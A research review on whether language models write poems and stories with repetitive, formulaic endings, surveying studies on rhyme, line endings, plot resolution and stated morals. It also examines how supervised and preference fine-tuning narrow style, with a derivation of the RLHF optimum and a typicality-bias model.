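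A limerick has five lines, but the median limerick in the study had 25 for both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, often because the models wrote several in a row. A quarter of GPT-3.5's sonnets also ran to 32 lines or more, whereas nearly all of GPT-4's had exactly 14. Walsh and colleagues suggest that the models sometimes know how to write a kind of poem "but don't know *when* to stop". Human poets also exceed fixed lengths, as Algernon Charles Swinburne did in a double sestina, but usually on purpose.

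When the prompt asked simply for "a poem", both models' poems had a median length of 36 lines. Habitually stopping at a certain length is also a formulaic way to end a poem, though it differs from habitually using a certain last line.

Walsh and colleagues also found that both models used "we", "us" and "our" more than human poets did, even after the researchers excluded poems about holidays and other occasions. A "we" in a last line is therefore weak evidence of a formulaic ending unless it first appears there. The same is true of "echo" and "whisper", since at least one of them appeared in 75% of GPT-4's poems.

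### An accidental count of endings

Brian Porter and Edouard Machery had ChatGPT-3.5 write 50 poems in the style of ten famous poets, and asked readers to tell them from real ones. A reply to their paper, *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal* (Davis, 2024), tabulated the stanzas and rhyme schemes of 49 of the poems, leaving out one that copied Chaucer. Of the 49, 42 were written entirely in four-line stanzas.

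The table doesn't list endings, but its rhyme schemes show that all 49 poems end on a rhyme and at least 36 end on a rhymed couplet. Nine others don't end on a couplet, and the remaining four mix rhyme schemes, so we can't tell whether they do.

A program that looked only for final couplets would find them in at least 73% of the poems. But nearly all of these 36 poems rhyme in couplets from the start or consist of a single couplet. Only the five imitations of Shakespeare, which are sonnets, finish their four-line stanzas and then add a separate couplet. Smith's "terminal modification" is therefore rare in this set, although couplets are common. The sample is also very small and comes from an old model, and ChatGPT was supposed to imitate particular poets.

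Davis found that a simple rule could identify ChatGPT's poems. The rule attributes a poem to ChatGPT if it is a Shakespearean sonnet, a single couplet or a series of quatrains rhymed AABB or ABAB. It was right about 88% of the time for both ChatGPT's poems and the human ones. The readers in the experiment did slightly worse than chance. The sameness is obvious when many of the poems are read together, which the readers had probably not done, and 90% of them read poetry no more than a few times a year.

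### Varied within a poem, alike across poems

A set of poems can be repetitive even if each poem has a varied vocabulary. In *POEMetric*, Li, Wang and Wilkinson (2026) asked 30 models to write poems matching the form and theme of 203 human poems, producing 6,090 model poems. The seven models they examined most closely scored higher than the human poets on variety of vocabulary within each poem.

Those models did much worse on what the study calls idiosyncrasy, meaning signs of a particular author. One of the seven, Gemini 2.5 Pro, also judged every poem on a five-point scale. It gave human poets an average of 3.95 for idiosyncrasy and the best of the seven models, DeepSeek-R1, 2.17. For overall quality, the scores were 4.22 and 3.20.

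The judge may have been biased, because it recognised 39% of the human poems or their authors' style and was also scoring its own poems. Seven human experts rated a smaller selection of 58 poems, which partly addresses the concern that recognition could have raised the human poems' scores. The experts identified only one of the 13 human poems as a famous work, but still rated the human poems higher on average than the models' (3.46 against 2.40 for DeepSeek-R1). Agreement between the judge and the experts was modest, with a weighted kappa of 0.36.

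The study used only fixed forms, whose rules already determine part of the ending. Even there, Li and colleagues found that some weaker models rhymed ballads ABAB when the prompt specified ABCB, a sign of habit in their use of form.

Older poetry generators also show less variety than human poets across a set of poems, even when each poem is varied on its own. Chen, Gröner and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Diversity in Automatic Poetry Generation*, trained 36 systems on English or German quatrains by human poets and drew 1,000 poems from each. Vocabulary was about as varied within each quatrain as in human quatrains, but it was less varied across the whole sample for nearly every system. The researchers also used embeddings to measure how similar each quatrain was to its closest match in the same sample. The average was 0.48 for the English human poems and 0.58 to 0.60 for GPT-2, a model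 from 2019. None of the systems produced poems as varied as the human ones.

Chen and colleagues did no preference fine-tuning, and GPT-2 predates today's tuned assistants, so some lack of variety can arise without preference tuning. It may come from training on a limited set of poems, or from sampling settings that the researchers borrowed from a chat model. The assistants that Heuser tested rhymed too much, but that doesn't seem to be a general weakness of language models. In Chen and colleagues' study, fewer than 15% of the human quatrains had no rhyme at all, and most of the systems produced unrhymed quatrains more often than that.

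### Korean line endings

Rhyme and quatrains are of little use for judging modern Korean poetry, which seldom has a fixed metre, so Park and colleagues compared 189 human poems with poems from eight models on five features, including line length, spacing and the variety of grammatical line endings. They trained a simple classifier to tell the human poems from GPT-4o's, then tested it on seven models not used in training. Given one human poem and one model poem, it would tell which was which 84% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing.

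The newest models were not the hardest to detect. The figure for GPT-5.2 was 96%, and it stayed above 95% when the researchers varied the temperature from 0.5 to 1.2. However, the classifier could reach 96% using only GPT-5.2's use of spaces, and 86% using only the variety and type of line endings. A classifier can also succeed when a model's poems are not alike, because they only have to differ from human ones. The more direct evidence of sameness is that the models reused a few types of line ending within a poem and varied their line lengths less.

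The researchers then added instructions to the prompt, asking for varied line endings, uneven lines and fewer connecting suffixes. This closed between 72% and 107% of the gap with human poets on most features. Five evaluators who had studied Korean literature ranked poems by GPT-5.2 and by humans on how naturally they read as human work. GPT-5.2's poems averaged 45.0 out of 80 with these instructions and 26.2 without them, while the human poems averaged 48.8, though the evaluators often disagreed.

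A model can easily follow an instruction to vary line endings within a poem because the earlier lines are in its context. In a new conversation, however, it has no record of how it ended its previous poem, so it cannot deliberately end the next one differently. Success with line endings is therefore only weak evidence that prompting would fix repetitive last lines across poems.

### What critics have noticed

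Critics of machine poetry tend to comment on its tone. Davis complains of "staggering banality" and finds no original thought, metaphor or phrase in the ChatGPT poems, with one arguable exception. An appendix lists especially bad passages, including a complete poem about the ocean, supposedly in the style of the American poet Dorothea Lasky. Its last line, "A world beneath the sea, full-grown", repeats "world", "beneath" and "sea" from the first two lines. A coder would record this as a return to the opening. But Davis chose the passages because they were inept and doesn't discuss how the poems end.

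Holyoak (2025), in *Human versus artificial creativity*, compared one GPT-5 poem with one of his own on the same theme. Two expert poets, who didn't know which was which, said the GPT-5 poem used a simple conventional structure to express bland platitudes. The study is limited because Holyoak wrote the human poem himself, and one pair of poems can't show that GPT-5 habitually writes this way.

A count of hopeful turns would include some poems written by humans, such as Holyoak's own poem about an old person searching through damaged memories. He had planned to emphasise resignation and noticed only afterwards that the poem ends hopefully, with a newborn who seems to ask who the speaker is and the silent answer "guess we'll see".

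Neither critic says that tuned models habitually end poems on an uplifting line. The 2023 forum remark about "hopelessly Hallmarkesque" verse comes closer, but it too describes whole poems. The idea is plausible, and many readers of chatbot poetry will recognise it, but these sources don't show how often tuned models end poems this way.

### How far the comparisons can be trusted

The studies differ in what they compare the models with.

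| Study | Newest models | Human poems | Base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matthews and Hamilton | Ministral 3, OLMo 3.1 | 1,442 | No |
| Heuser | Llama 3.1, OLMo 2 | 12,293 | Llama 3.1 only |
| Walsh and colleagues | GPT-4 | 3,692 | No |
| Li and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.5 | 203 | No |
| Park and colleagues | GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 | 189 | No |

The human poems are a weak point in most of these studies. Websites like the Poetry Foundation's favour prestigious poets, and someone who asks a chatbot for a birthday poem may not want anything like prizewinning free verse. Amateur poets probably rhyme much more than the 4% that Heuser reports for published postwar poets, so the models might look less strange if compared with amateurs. The mix of forms also affects the comparison. Sonnets make up 22% of the human entries that Walsh and colleagues used but only 4% of the models' poems. Li and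 colleagues kept just 203 of 1,309 human poems because the rest didn't follow a strict enough pattern, which removed many of the poets who experiment with form.

These objections mostly affect the measured gap between the models and human poets, and matter less for the repetition itself. No plausible set of human poems would open with "in twilight's hush" one time in six, and the comparison between the two versions of Llama 3.1 doesn't depend on a human baseline.

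The age and size of the models are harder to discount. None of the studies includes the strongest models of late 2026, and the largest study used only small ones. GPT-4 was better than GPT-3.5 at keeping to the right length and avoiding iambic metre when the form called for something else. Newer models may have lost some of the habits described here and acquired others. The Korean results show that a recent model's poems can still be easy to recognize, but not that the model repeats itself as much as the smaller ones.

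There appears to be no published count of last lines from before and after preference tuning, though a small study could easily have been missed. The closest available option would be to use the poems that Matthews and Hamilton generated, but they chose not to release them because they don't want to help models write better poetry. They did release the prompts, so other researchers could generate a similar collection. About 5% of the original poems had commentary after the last line, which researchers would need to remove so that a program doesn't record a chatbot's closing remark as the end of the poem.

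## Do machine-written stories end in the same way?

Machine-written stories do end in the same way to some extent. Models often settle their plots through the main character's own choices, state the theme outright and make the outcome easy to predict. The evidence is more direct than it is for poems, because several researchers have recorded how plots resolve. But most of them examined whole stories, and none sorted a large set of final passages into types and counted them.

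### Stated lessons and settled plots

For *StoryScope* (2026), Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues took 10,272 human short stories, had a model infer a writing prompt from each, and had five other models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, write stories from the prompts. Including the originals, the collection has 61,608 stories averaging about 4,750 words.

To find out how the stories differed, the researchers had GPT-5.1 summarise 600 of them in a fixed template covering features such as plot, characters and time. GPT-5.1 then compared the six versions of each story and proposed multiple-choice questions that might distinguish them, such as whether the main character's choices or outside events bring about the resolution. The researchers merged near-duplicates, leaving 304 questions, which Gemini 3 Flash answered for every story in the main set. In an early trial without the templates,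 the most useful questions were mostly about style.

Gemini's answers were consistent over five runs, with an agreement of 0.90, where 1 is perfect. Two people also answered 240 items from 12 stories. Their agreement with Gemini, measured by kappa, was 0.91 and 0.77, and their agreement with each other was 0.74, so Gemini did about as well as a second person. The 240 items can't cover all 304 questions, so this check may have missed some about endings.

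Four of the answers bear on how stories end:

| Answer | Human stories | Models' stories |
|---|---|---|
| The narrator comments on the theme directly | 52% | 77% |
| The main character's choices bring about the resolution | 46% | 69% |
| The resolution comes through inner understanding or acceptance | 27% | 47% |
| The story has no subplots | 57% | 79% |

Russell and colleagues illustrate the first row with a story about grief that ends with the narrator stating the lesson learned. However, the question covers the whole story, so 77% is not the share of stories that end on a moral. They also write that the models leave fewer loose ends, but give no figure for this. The subplot row is the closest substitute, since a story with one plot has fewer plotlines to leave unresolved.

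These shares imply some repetition. Two of the models' stories picked at random would both resolve through inner understanding about 22% of the time (0.47²), compared with 7% for two human stories. But more than half of the models' stories resolve in other ways.

The study's design probably makes the gaps look larger. Each prompt preserved the original story's thematic direction, and a writer who starts from a stated theme may be more likely to restate it. The table also contains only features that the researchers chose partly because people and models differed on them by at least 20 percentage points. Length could matter too, since shorter stories have less room for subplots, and Gemini, DeepSeek and Kimi averaged about 3,000 words, roughly half of what the prompts asked for. A classifier trained on the narrative features was just as accurate on stories of matched length, but the study doesn't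 give matched figures for the individual answers.

The five models also differ. Gemini wrote the tidiest endings and drew them out the longest, Claude favoured quiet endings and epilogues, and GPT-5.4 more often left a reconciliation partial or ambiguous. Polishing the prose doesn't remove the models' shared habits. When Gemini rewrote 278 of its own stories to cut clichés and purple prose, the classifier's score fell only from 95.5% to 93.9%.

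### The helpful policeman

In Franz Kafka's short story "Give It Up", a man hurrying to the station asks a policeman the way. The policeman tells him to give it up and turns away. For *Echoes in AI* (2025), Xu, Jojic and colleagues gave GPT-4 the story up to that reply and sampled 100 continuations. None resembled Kafka's. In 50 of them the policeman tells the man to take the second left, and in 18 the second right. In some others he walks the man there. A bakery is a landmark in 16 of the 100.

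The prompt stops just before the story's end, so these continuations are endings. Two continuations drawn at random give the same directions at least 28% of the time, counting only matches on the two most common directions. Agreement would be far higher if we recorded only whether the policeman helps, since he helps in all five continuations that the paper prints. But Kafka wrote only one ending, so we can't judge from it how varied a hundred human endings would be. Most people who hadn't read the story might also have the policeman give directions.

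Xu and colleagues then tested 100 stories and plot summaries, half from a Reddit writing forum and half from Wikipedia's pages on television episodes, along with versions by GPT-4 and Llama 3. They cut each story into short segments. From each point *j* in the story, a model wrote 20 new continuations, and GPT-4 judged what share of them, $p_{i,j}$, contained an event like the one in a later segment *i*. The segment's score is

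$$SG_i=\frac{-\sum_{j=1}^{i-1}\lambda^{j}\log p_{i,j}}{\sum_{j=1}^{i-1}\lambda^{j}}$$

with λ set to 0.9, which gives more weight to continuations written from less of the story. An event that the model keeps reinventing gets a low score. The models' own stories scored well below the human ones, and Llama's stories scored almost as low when GPT-4 wrote the continuations, so the two models share many of their plots. The human scores don't show how often people repeat each other, though. They show only that a model seldom reinvents what people wrote.

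*Echoes in AI* and *StoryScope* seem to disagree about endings. *Echoes in AI* found that the models' stories often rush to an abrupt resolution and leave suspenseful plot threads open, while human writers resolve them. The difference may come from the older models in *Echoes in AI* or from the length of its stories, typically about 500 words. The two findings are also compatible, because a narrator can state what the characters have learned and still leave parts of the plot unexplained.

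### Victories and village festivals

The nearest thing to a count of ending types is a very small test on Chinese web fiction. For *Creative Convergence or Imitation?* (2026), Ma, Shi and colleagues had three models continue the same fantasy text five times each. They labelled the events with 34 plot functions adapted from the folklorist Vladimir Propp's analysis of Russian folktales. All five of Doubao's continuations end with the hero gaining an item or a new ability. All five of DeepSeek-R1's have a victory or defeat as the last or second-last event. Qwen3's five continuations end on three different functions.

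The test used one starting text and no human continuations. The genre also has its own formulas. In a sample of popular web novels, Ma and colleagues found that at least 60% of battle scenes followed a standard sequence from opening situation to struggle to outcome. A model that ends on a victory may be following the genre correctly.

In *AI-generated stories favour stability over change* (2025), Rettberg and Wigers describe a less warlike formula. They asked OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini for 50 stories for each of 236 countries, requesting a "potential" Norwegian story, for example, or a Ghanaian or American one. In the typical plot, someone lives in or returns to a small town that is losing touch with its traditions. They organise a festival or another community event, which revives the town. The American heroine usually decides to stay. Villages often become a beacon of hope or of ecological living,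 but little else changes.

The Palestinian and Israeli stories mostly follow the same course, with neighbours reconciling through art or storytelling. In one Palestinian story, however, soldiers return during the festival and the ending acknowledges that the struggle will continue, although the heroine is still described as "a beacon of hope".

Rettberg and Wigers based their description of the plot largely on close reading, and give no percentage for any type of ending. They also had no human stories for comparison. They acknowledge that the prompt may have caused some of the sameness, because asking for a national story encourages writing about heritage and landscape. The formula is also familiar from human work. They cite a *New York Times* analysis of 424 Hallmark films, which found that the heroine returns to the small town where she grew up in 40% of them.

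### Whose stories resemble each other?

Human stories written from the same prompt provide a better baseline. For *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026), D K and Hatzel collected 44 prompts from Reddit, each with two human stories of 200 to 300 words, and had ten models write two stories per prompt. They then asked which of two stories was closer in narrative to a third. For the full comparison, software made 53,240 such choices using embeddings of each story's themes, actions and outcomes. It agreed with human annotators 82% of the time, compared with 86% agreement among the annotators themselves.

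When one of the two candidates was by the same model as the reference, the software chose it 80% to 90% of the time for most of the larger models. When the reference was human, the software chose the other human story only 30.8% of the time, which means a person's story was usually closer to a model's than to another person's. This can happen if human stories vary widely and the models' stories sit near the middle, because the middle is closer to most human stories than they are to each other. People's judgments of 100 sets of stories showed the same pattern, although only 11 of those sets tested this comparison.

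Outcomes are part of the similarity score, but D K and Hatzel don't report them separately. Two stories could score as similar because they share a premise and a middle, even if they end differently.

People who write with a model's help may also end up with more similar stories. Doshi and Hauser (2024) compared stories written with and without AI ideas. According to Xu and colleagues' summary, AI help seemed to make individual writers more creative but made their work less varied as a group. Doshi and Hauser compared embeddings of whole texts, so their study doesn't show whether the endings converged.

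### Can a reader see the ending coming?

*Spoiler Alert* (Sui, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measures how early a story gives away its outcome, which is different from whether its ending repeats those of other stories. At sentence breaks throughout the story, the language model Qwen3-32B reads the text so far and predicts the ending 100 times. A smaller model then checks each prediction against the rest of the story. The no-rate is the share of predictions that fail this check.

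In John Updike's "Snowing in Greenwich Village", for example, a married man walks a woman home and goes up to her apartment. At 91% of the way through the story, 45 of the 100 predictions still failed, including one that he pulls her into an embrace. Over the last fifth of a story, the average no-rate was 0.61 for 261 stories from *The New Yorker*, 0.31 and 0.38 for two sets of amateur stories, and 0.22 for stories by ten leading models. Sui and colleagues report that neither length nor genre explains this order.

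A popular benchmark ranks the same groups differently. With Claude Sonnet 4 as judge, the ten models' stories averaged 81.9 out of 100 and the *New Yorker* stories 78.6. None of the benchmark's 22 criteria directly measures tension, so a developer could improve a model's score without making its endings harder to guess. But planning can help. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 first wrote a detailed plan based on the structure of an admired story, its no-rate for the last fifth rose from 0.14 to 0.34.

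The figures for the ends of stories are less reliable than the overall ranking, because the automatic judge was weakest there. Two people judging the same late predictions had a kappa of 0.50, while the judge's kappa with them was 0.27. The judge's prompt was also looser, accepting a match in general direction, while the people had to find the specific event.

Sui and colleagues say that their metric does not measure the ending. A hundred stories could end in different ways and all have low no-rates, if each made its outcome obvious by the halfway point. A low no-rate could also mean that the story has an ending Qwen would predict for almost any story, which would be evidence of a formula. Comparing the predictions for one story with the endings of others would help distinguish these explanations.

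### Distinct endings and repeated endings

A small study, presented as a conference poster, used the Stanford Literary Lab's method of comparing the vocabulary of a story's last ten sentences with that of the rest of the story. It covered 25 popular human stories and 25 by ChatGPT-4o. The vocabulary changed more at the end of ChatGPT's stories than at the end of the human ones.

There are two reasons to doubt that this is specific to endings. ChatGPT's stories averaged about 1,100 words and the human ones about 6,700, so ten sentences made up a much larger share of a ChatGPT story. The poster also found that words were farther apart in meaning throughout ChatGPT's stories than in the human ones, so ten sentences from the middle might have stood out just as much.

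Even a reliable result would not show that ChatGPT repeats its endings, because the method compares each ending only with its own story. To test for repetition, a researcher could use the same embeddings to measure the distance between the endings of different stories, then do the same for passages of equal length from the middle. If the endings are formulaic, they should be closer together than the middles. Human endings may converge somewhat too, so the researcher would also need to run the comparison on human stories of similar length.

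### Is tuning responsible?

Most of these studies can't show whether preference tuning causes these patterns. *StoryScope*, *Echoes in AI*, *Spoiler Alert* and the poster compare tuned models with people but not with untuned models, so the differences could come from the base model's training data, any later stage of training or the prompts. The web-fiction and national-story studies also lack an untuned model.

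D K and Hatzel come closest, because their ten models include three checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3. The checkpoint that had only supervised fine-tuning was the least repetitive of the ten. The software matched its two stories 62.6% of the time, and it matched stories from the checkpoints after DPO and reinforcement learning more often, which suggests that preference fine-tuning narrowed the stories further. The researchers left out the base model because it didn't write coherent stories or keep to the word limit, so the comparison can't show how much supervised fine-tuning had already narrowed them. It also doesn't show whether the endings changed more than the rest of the stories.

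### What carries over to poems

The stated lesson carries over most easily from stories to poems. A narrator who explains what a story meant is making what Barbara Herrnstein Smith calls an unqualified assertion, a thematic device that poems also use to create closure. If tuned models do the same in verse, their last lines should contain more general statements than human last lines do. We can't predict how many more from the 77% figure, because it includes comments anywhere in a story.

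Plot resolution mostly doesn't carry over to poetry. A lyric about a harbour at dusk has no plot to resolve, so it makes little sense to ask whether the main character's choices settle the outcome. The question does apply to ballads and other narrative poems, such as "The Eve of St. Agnes", where the lovers escape. Inner acceptance partly carries over. The speaker of an elegy can come to accept a death without any change in events, and a coder could record that as a turn of feeling.

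Russell and colleagues chose long stories partly because shorter texts can't support such detailed narrative features. Most poems are much shorter than the stories in any of these studies. A coder who sees only a poem's final couplet may recognise a moral or a note of hope, but will need the rest of the poem to decide whether anything has been resolved.

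## At which stage does style narrow, and why?

Style narrows during both supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and preference fine-tuning. How much each stage contributes depends on the training data and on what researchers compare. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) usually adds little. The mathematics of preference fine-tuning gives good reason to expect narrowing, and raters' preference for familiar text could make it worse. It has been much harder to trace a particular assistant's habits to a particular cause.

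### Four checkpoints, the same stories

The most detailed stage-by-stage evidence on fiction is in *Narrative Flattening*. Li and colleagues took 3,023 stories from *The New Yorker*, 230 from writing workshops and 100 from a self-publishing website. They cut each story at four points, between 40% and 90% of the way through, and had four checkpoints of a 32-billion-parameter Olmo model write the rest. The checkpoints share the same pretraining, so any differences must come from later training or from how the researchers prompted them.

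To measure style, they used embeddings designed to represent how a sentence is written rather than what it is about. A separate classifier labelled the main emotion of each sentence, with "conflict" covering anger, annoyance, disapproval and disgust. These are the results for the *New Yorker* stories:

| Writer | Variance of style across stories (human = 1) | Distance from human style (MMD²) | Conflict | Neutral |
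|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 1 | – | 20% | 29% |
| Base | 6.03 | 0.25 | 47% | 13% |
| SFT | 0.84 | 0.41 | 11% | 35% |
| DPO | 0.49 | 0.53 | 8% | 43% |
| RLVR | 0.52 | 0.52 | 8% | 45% |

The base model's style varied six times as much as the human writers' style. SFT brought the variance slightly below the human level, DPO cut it to about half, and RLVR hardly changed it. Meanwhile, the distance from human style grew, so the SFT checkpoint's writing varied nearly as much as human writing but in different ways. Emotion changed similarly, from far too much conflict in the base model to too little in the tuned checkpoints.

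By the final checkpoint, the source of the story also had almost no effect on style. The largest difference between any two collections was an MMD² of 0.01, whereas the human continuations differed by up to 0.61 between *The New Yorker* and the other two collections.

Li and colleagues argue that tuning goes further than a good editor would in cutting melodrama and making the style consistent. The tuned checkpoints reduce emotion to below the human level, and their writing differs most from *The New Yorker*, which has professional editors. The argument is reasonable, although the researchers didn't ask readers whether they found the results flat.

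The pattern is less certain outside the Olmo family. Li and colleagues compared the base and tuned versions of Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 3. All three wrote fewer sentences of conflict, surprise or curiosity after tuning. In Llama 3.1's continuations of *New Yorker* stories, the share of such sentences fell from 68% to 35%, compared with 41% for people. But style narrowed less consistently across these models.

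### What the study shows about endings

With the cut at 90%, the model writes only the last tenth of a story, so this part of the study comes close to testing endings. The narrowing went in the same direction at all four cut points. However, the measurements cover style, emotion and changes of topic throughout each continuation, and none records how the story ended. The tuned checkpoints also received an instruction to conclude the story, whereas the base model received only the story so far and may often have stopped without concluding it.

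The emotion labels give some reason to doubt that tuned models are sentimental throughout. The classifier labelled 5.6% of the final checkpoint's sentences as warm or affectionate, compared with 6.4% of human sentences. If this model tends to end on a comforting note, it must do so in just a few sentences.

### How much of this is SFT?

Relative to the base model, SFT accounts for nearly all the narrowing, with the fall from 6.03 to 0.84. But compared with human writers, SFT leaves a shortfall of 0.16 and DPO adds another 0.35, so about two-thirds of the shortfall appears at DPO.

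The base model's score may also overstate its useful variety. Li and colleagues sampled every checkpoint at a temperature of 1.2, which can make a base model's output incoherent. Its continuations of the *New Yorker* stories also averaged only 12 sentences, compared with 56 for the human ones, and an average over fewer sentences is noisier. The researchers still found the collapse when they repeated the analysis with a fixed number of sentences, so length isn't the whole explanation.

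The prompts also complicate the comparison, because the tuned checkpoints received instructions in a chat format and the base model did not. Li and colleagues therefore attribute the change between base and SFT to the new format and the training together. The format may matter quite a lot, since Karouzos and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Yun and colleagues in which chat templates themselves reduced diversity.

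Li and colleagues also compared five continuations of the same opening by the same checkpoint. The variance among them was still 0.83 of the base model's level after SFT, but only about 0.4 after DPO and after RLVR.

### The same method with different data

Karouzos and colleagues found that the stage responsible for the narrowing can change with the training data. They followed two lines of assistants, Think and Instruct, both trained from the same 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 base model through SFT, DPO and RLVR, in that order. The table shows how much each stage changed the average distance between answers to the same prompt, as a percentage of the base model's distance, over 15 kinds of task.

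| Line | SFT | DPO | RLVR | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |

Think's SFT data was about 2.3 million worked answers from only two other models. The Instruct line started from Think's SFT checkpoint, was trained further on answers from a wider range of sources, and regained a median of 40% of the diversity Think had lost. DPO then removed much of that gain. Both lines ended with about a third of the original diversity, though they lost it at different stages.

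On story prompts, the final assistants' responses varied less in meaning than the base model's, but Think's varied more in wording. Its score on the corrected version of distinct-*n* was 0.80, up from 0.23 for the base model. The base model may have scored low because the researchers sampled at a temperature of 0.6, where base models tend to get stuck repeating themselves.

Karouzos and colleagues also tested models trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model, without SFT or DPO. These models kept 93% of the base model's diversity on average, and nearly all of it on stories. An AI judge preferred their stories to the base model's only about half the time, so the stories were no better. The training rewards mostly concerned mathematics, code and following instructions, so nothing in the training favoured a particular kind of story. Rewards for passing code tests narrowed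 the output more than rewards for following instructions, which suggests that the choice of reward matters more than the use of reinforcement learning.

Some of the lost diversity consisted of mistakes. On one programming test, less than 10% of the narrowing remained when only correct programs were compared. On a test of following formatting instructions, 83% remained among correct responses. The same calculation isn't possible for poems, because they can't be checked for correctness, but some of a base model's variety in verse is probably text that is no longer part of the poem.

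Several other comparisons suggest that DPO narrows style. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, tested checkpoints of Tulu 3, an open assistant built on Llama 3.1 70B. Its embedding-based diversity score for creative writing fell from 22.5% for the base model to 5.3% after DPO. Karouzos and colleagues cite a 2025 study of storytelling by Peeperkorn and colleagues that found the steepest drop at DPO. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) reports a similar result by Liu, in which SFT preserved diversity and DPO reduced it, though the test used factual questions. D K and Hatzel's comparison of stories also supports this pattern. Overall, there is good evidence that preference fine-tuning narrows fiction further than SFT alone. How much of the narrowing comes from SFT varies, largely with how many different writers or models produced its training examples.

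### Where the suspicion of RLHF came from

Three studies from 2024 helped to establish that tuning reduces variety. In one of them, Kirk and colleagues compared models after SFT with models after RLHF. Skobelev and colleagues report that Kirk's group found RLHF made summaries more alike, both for the same text and across different texts, but found no meaningful difference when models followed general instructions. The result across different texts is more relevant to endings, because formulaic endings recur even when the subject changes.

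O'Mahony and colleagues attributed much of the collapse in creative tasks to the reward step. Padmakumar and He found that essays became less diverse in content when people wrote them with the help of InstructGPT, an early OpenAI assistant. Their study concerns the effect on human writers, so it can't show which stage of InstructGPT's training was responsible. Heuser's comparison of rhyme in the two versions of Llama 3.1 can't isolate the responsible stage either.

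### Why a reward narrows the choice

RLHF has two aims that pull against each other. The model should score well with the reward model, and it should stay close to a reference model, usually the SFT checkpoint. For a single prompt, let $\pi(y)$ be the probability that the model writes text *y*, $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ the reference model's probability and $r(y)$ the reward. Training tries to maximise

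$$J(\pi)=\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y)-\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

The first sum is the average reward. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model has moved from the reference, and β sets the penalty for moving. To find the best $\pi$, define

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

where *Z* is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving this for $r(y)$ and substituting the result into the first formula gives

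$$J(\pi)=\beta\ln Z-\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi^*(y)}$$

The remaining sum is another KL divergence. It is never negative and equals zero only when $\pi$ and $\pi^*$ are the same, so $\pi^*$ is the best possible model. DPO trains toward the same solution.

The exponential in $\pi^*$ can turn a mild preference into a strong tendency. Suppose that a poem could end in two ways, one consoling and one not, that are equally likely before preference tuning, and that raters prefer the consoling ending 55% of the time. Reward models usually rely on the Bradley–Terry model, which sets the difference between two endings' rewards equal to the logarithm of the odds that a rater prefers one ending to the other. Here the difference is ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.20. If β is 0.1, the consoling ending becomes $e^{0.20/0.1}$, or about 7.4, times as likely as the other, so the ideal model would use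 it in 88% of poems. The share would match the raters' 55% only if β were 1.

Style narrows in this example even if the raters are good and the reward model is accurate, because each consoling ending really is slightly more popular than its alternative. Training rewards poems one at a time and doesn't reward variety across the collection. The penalty protects variety only indirectly, by keeping the model near the reference.

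The story about the OpenAI model whose fiction always led to a wedding party fits this account. A reward for positive sentiment makes a wedding a safe ending, and training too hard on that reward has much the same effect as choosing a very small β. But the derivation describes an ideal solution that real training may never reach, so it predicts the direction of the change better than the amount.

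### If raters favour the familiar

The reference model's own habits can also affect the reward. *Verbalized Sampling* proposes that raters have a typicality bias, meaning that they favour conventional text even when it is no better than the alternative. The proposal draws on research in psychology, including the finding that people tend to like things more after repeated exposure. The researchers write the reward as

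$$r(y)=r_{\text{true}}(y)+\alpha\ln\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$$

where $r_{\text{true}}$ is the real quality of the text and α is the strength of the bias. They use a base model's probability as a stand-in for how typical a text is. Substituting this reward into the formula for $\pi^*$ gives

$$\pi^*(y)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\;e^{r_{\text{true}}(y)/\beta}$$

When several endings are equally good, the second factor is the same for all of them and cancels out. The bias then raises each reference probability to the power 1 + α/β.

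Suppose that the reference model gives three equally good endings probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and that α/β is 2. The power is then 3, and cubing the probabilities gives 0.125, 0.027 and 0.008, which rescale to about 0.78, 0.17 and 0.05. The effective number of endings, calculated from the chance that two samples match, falls from 2.6 to 1.6. Sampling these three endings from the reference model at a temperature of one-third would give the same probabilities.

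Unlike the consoling ending in the earlier example, which raters preferred for what it offered, the first ending here gains only because it was already the most common. The bias works as a tiebreaker, so it should matter most for tasks like poetry, where many answers are about equally good. On a sum with one right answer, the difference in real quality would usually outweigh the bias.

### How strong is the evidence for this bias?

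To test the idea, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a collection of answers that people had rated for both correctness and helpfulness. They found 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness scores, and calculated each answer's probability under two large base models. Raters tended to find the more probable answer more helpful. The estimate of α was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B Base and 0.65 with GLM 4.5 Base. An answer's chance of being rated more helpful rose by 17 to 19 percentage points when its probability went from relatively low to relatively high, a difference of two standard deviations.

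Some of the apparent bias could be a sensible preference for clarity. Even among answers matched for correctness, a clear, well-organised one may be both more probable and more helpful than a muddled one. The ratings also measure the helpfulness of assistants' answers, which is a poor guide to which last lines people prefer in creative writing.

The estimate of 0.57 also can't be inserted directly into the formula, because the derivation uses the log probability of a whole text, while the test used the average per token. In a 200-token answer, a weight of 0.57 on the average equals a weight of only 0.003 on the total. If β is 0.1, the power in the formula is then about 1.03, not the 6.7 that direct insertion gives. A power of 1.03 is roughly equivalent to lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.97. The test therefore supports the existence of a bias, but not the claim that the bias is strong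 enough to cause a collapse like Tulu 3's. The example with α/β equal to 2 illustrates the mechanism but does not estimate its size.

A second test in *Verbalized Sampling* provides weaker evidence. Five base models assigned a higher probability to the preferred answer in about 52% to 62% of pairs from four preference datasets. The test does not control for answer quality, and in one dataset, UltraFeedback, GPT-4 rather than people rated the answers.

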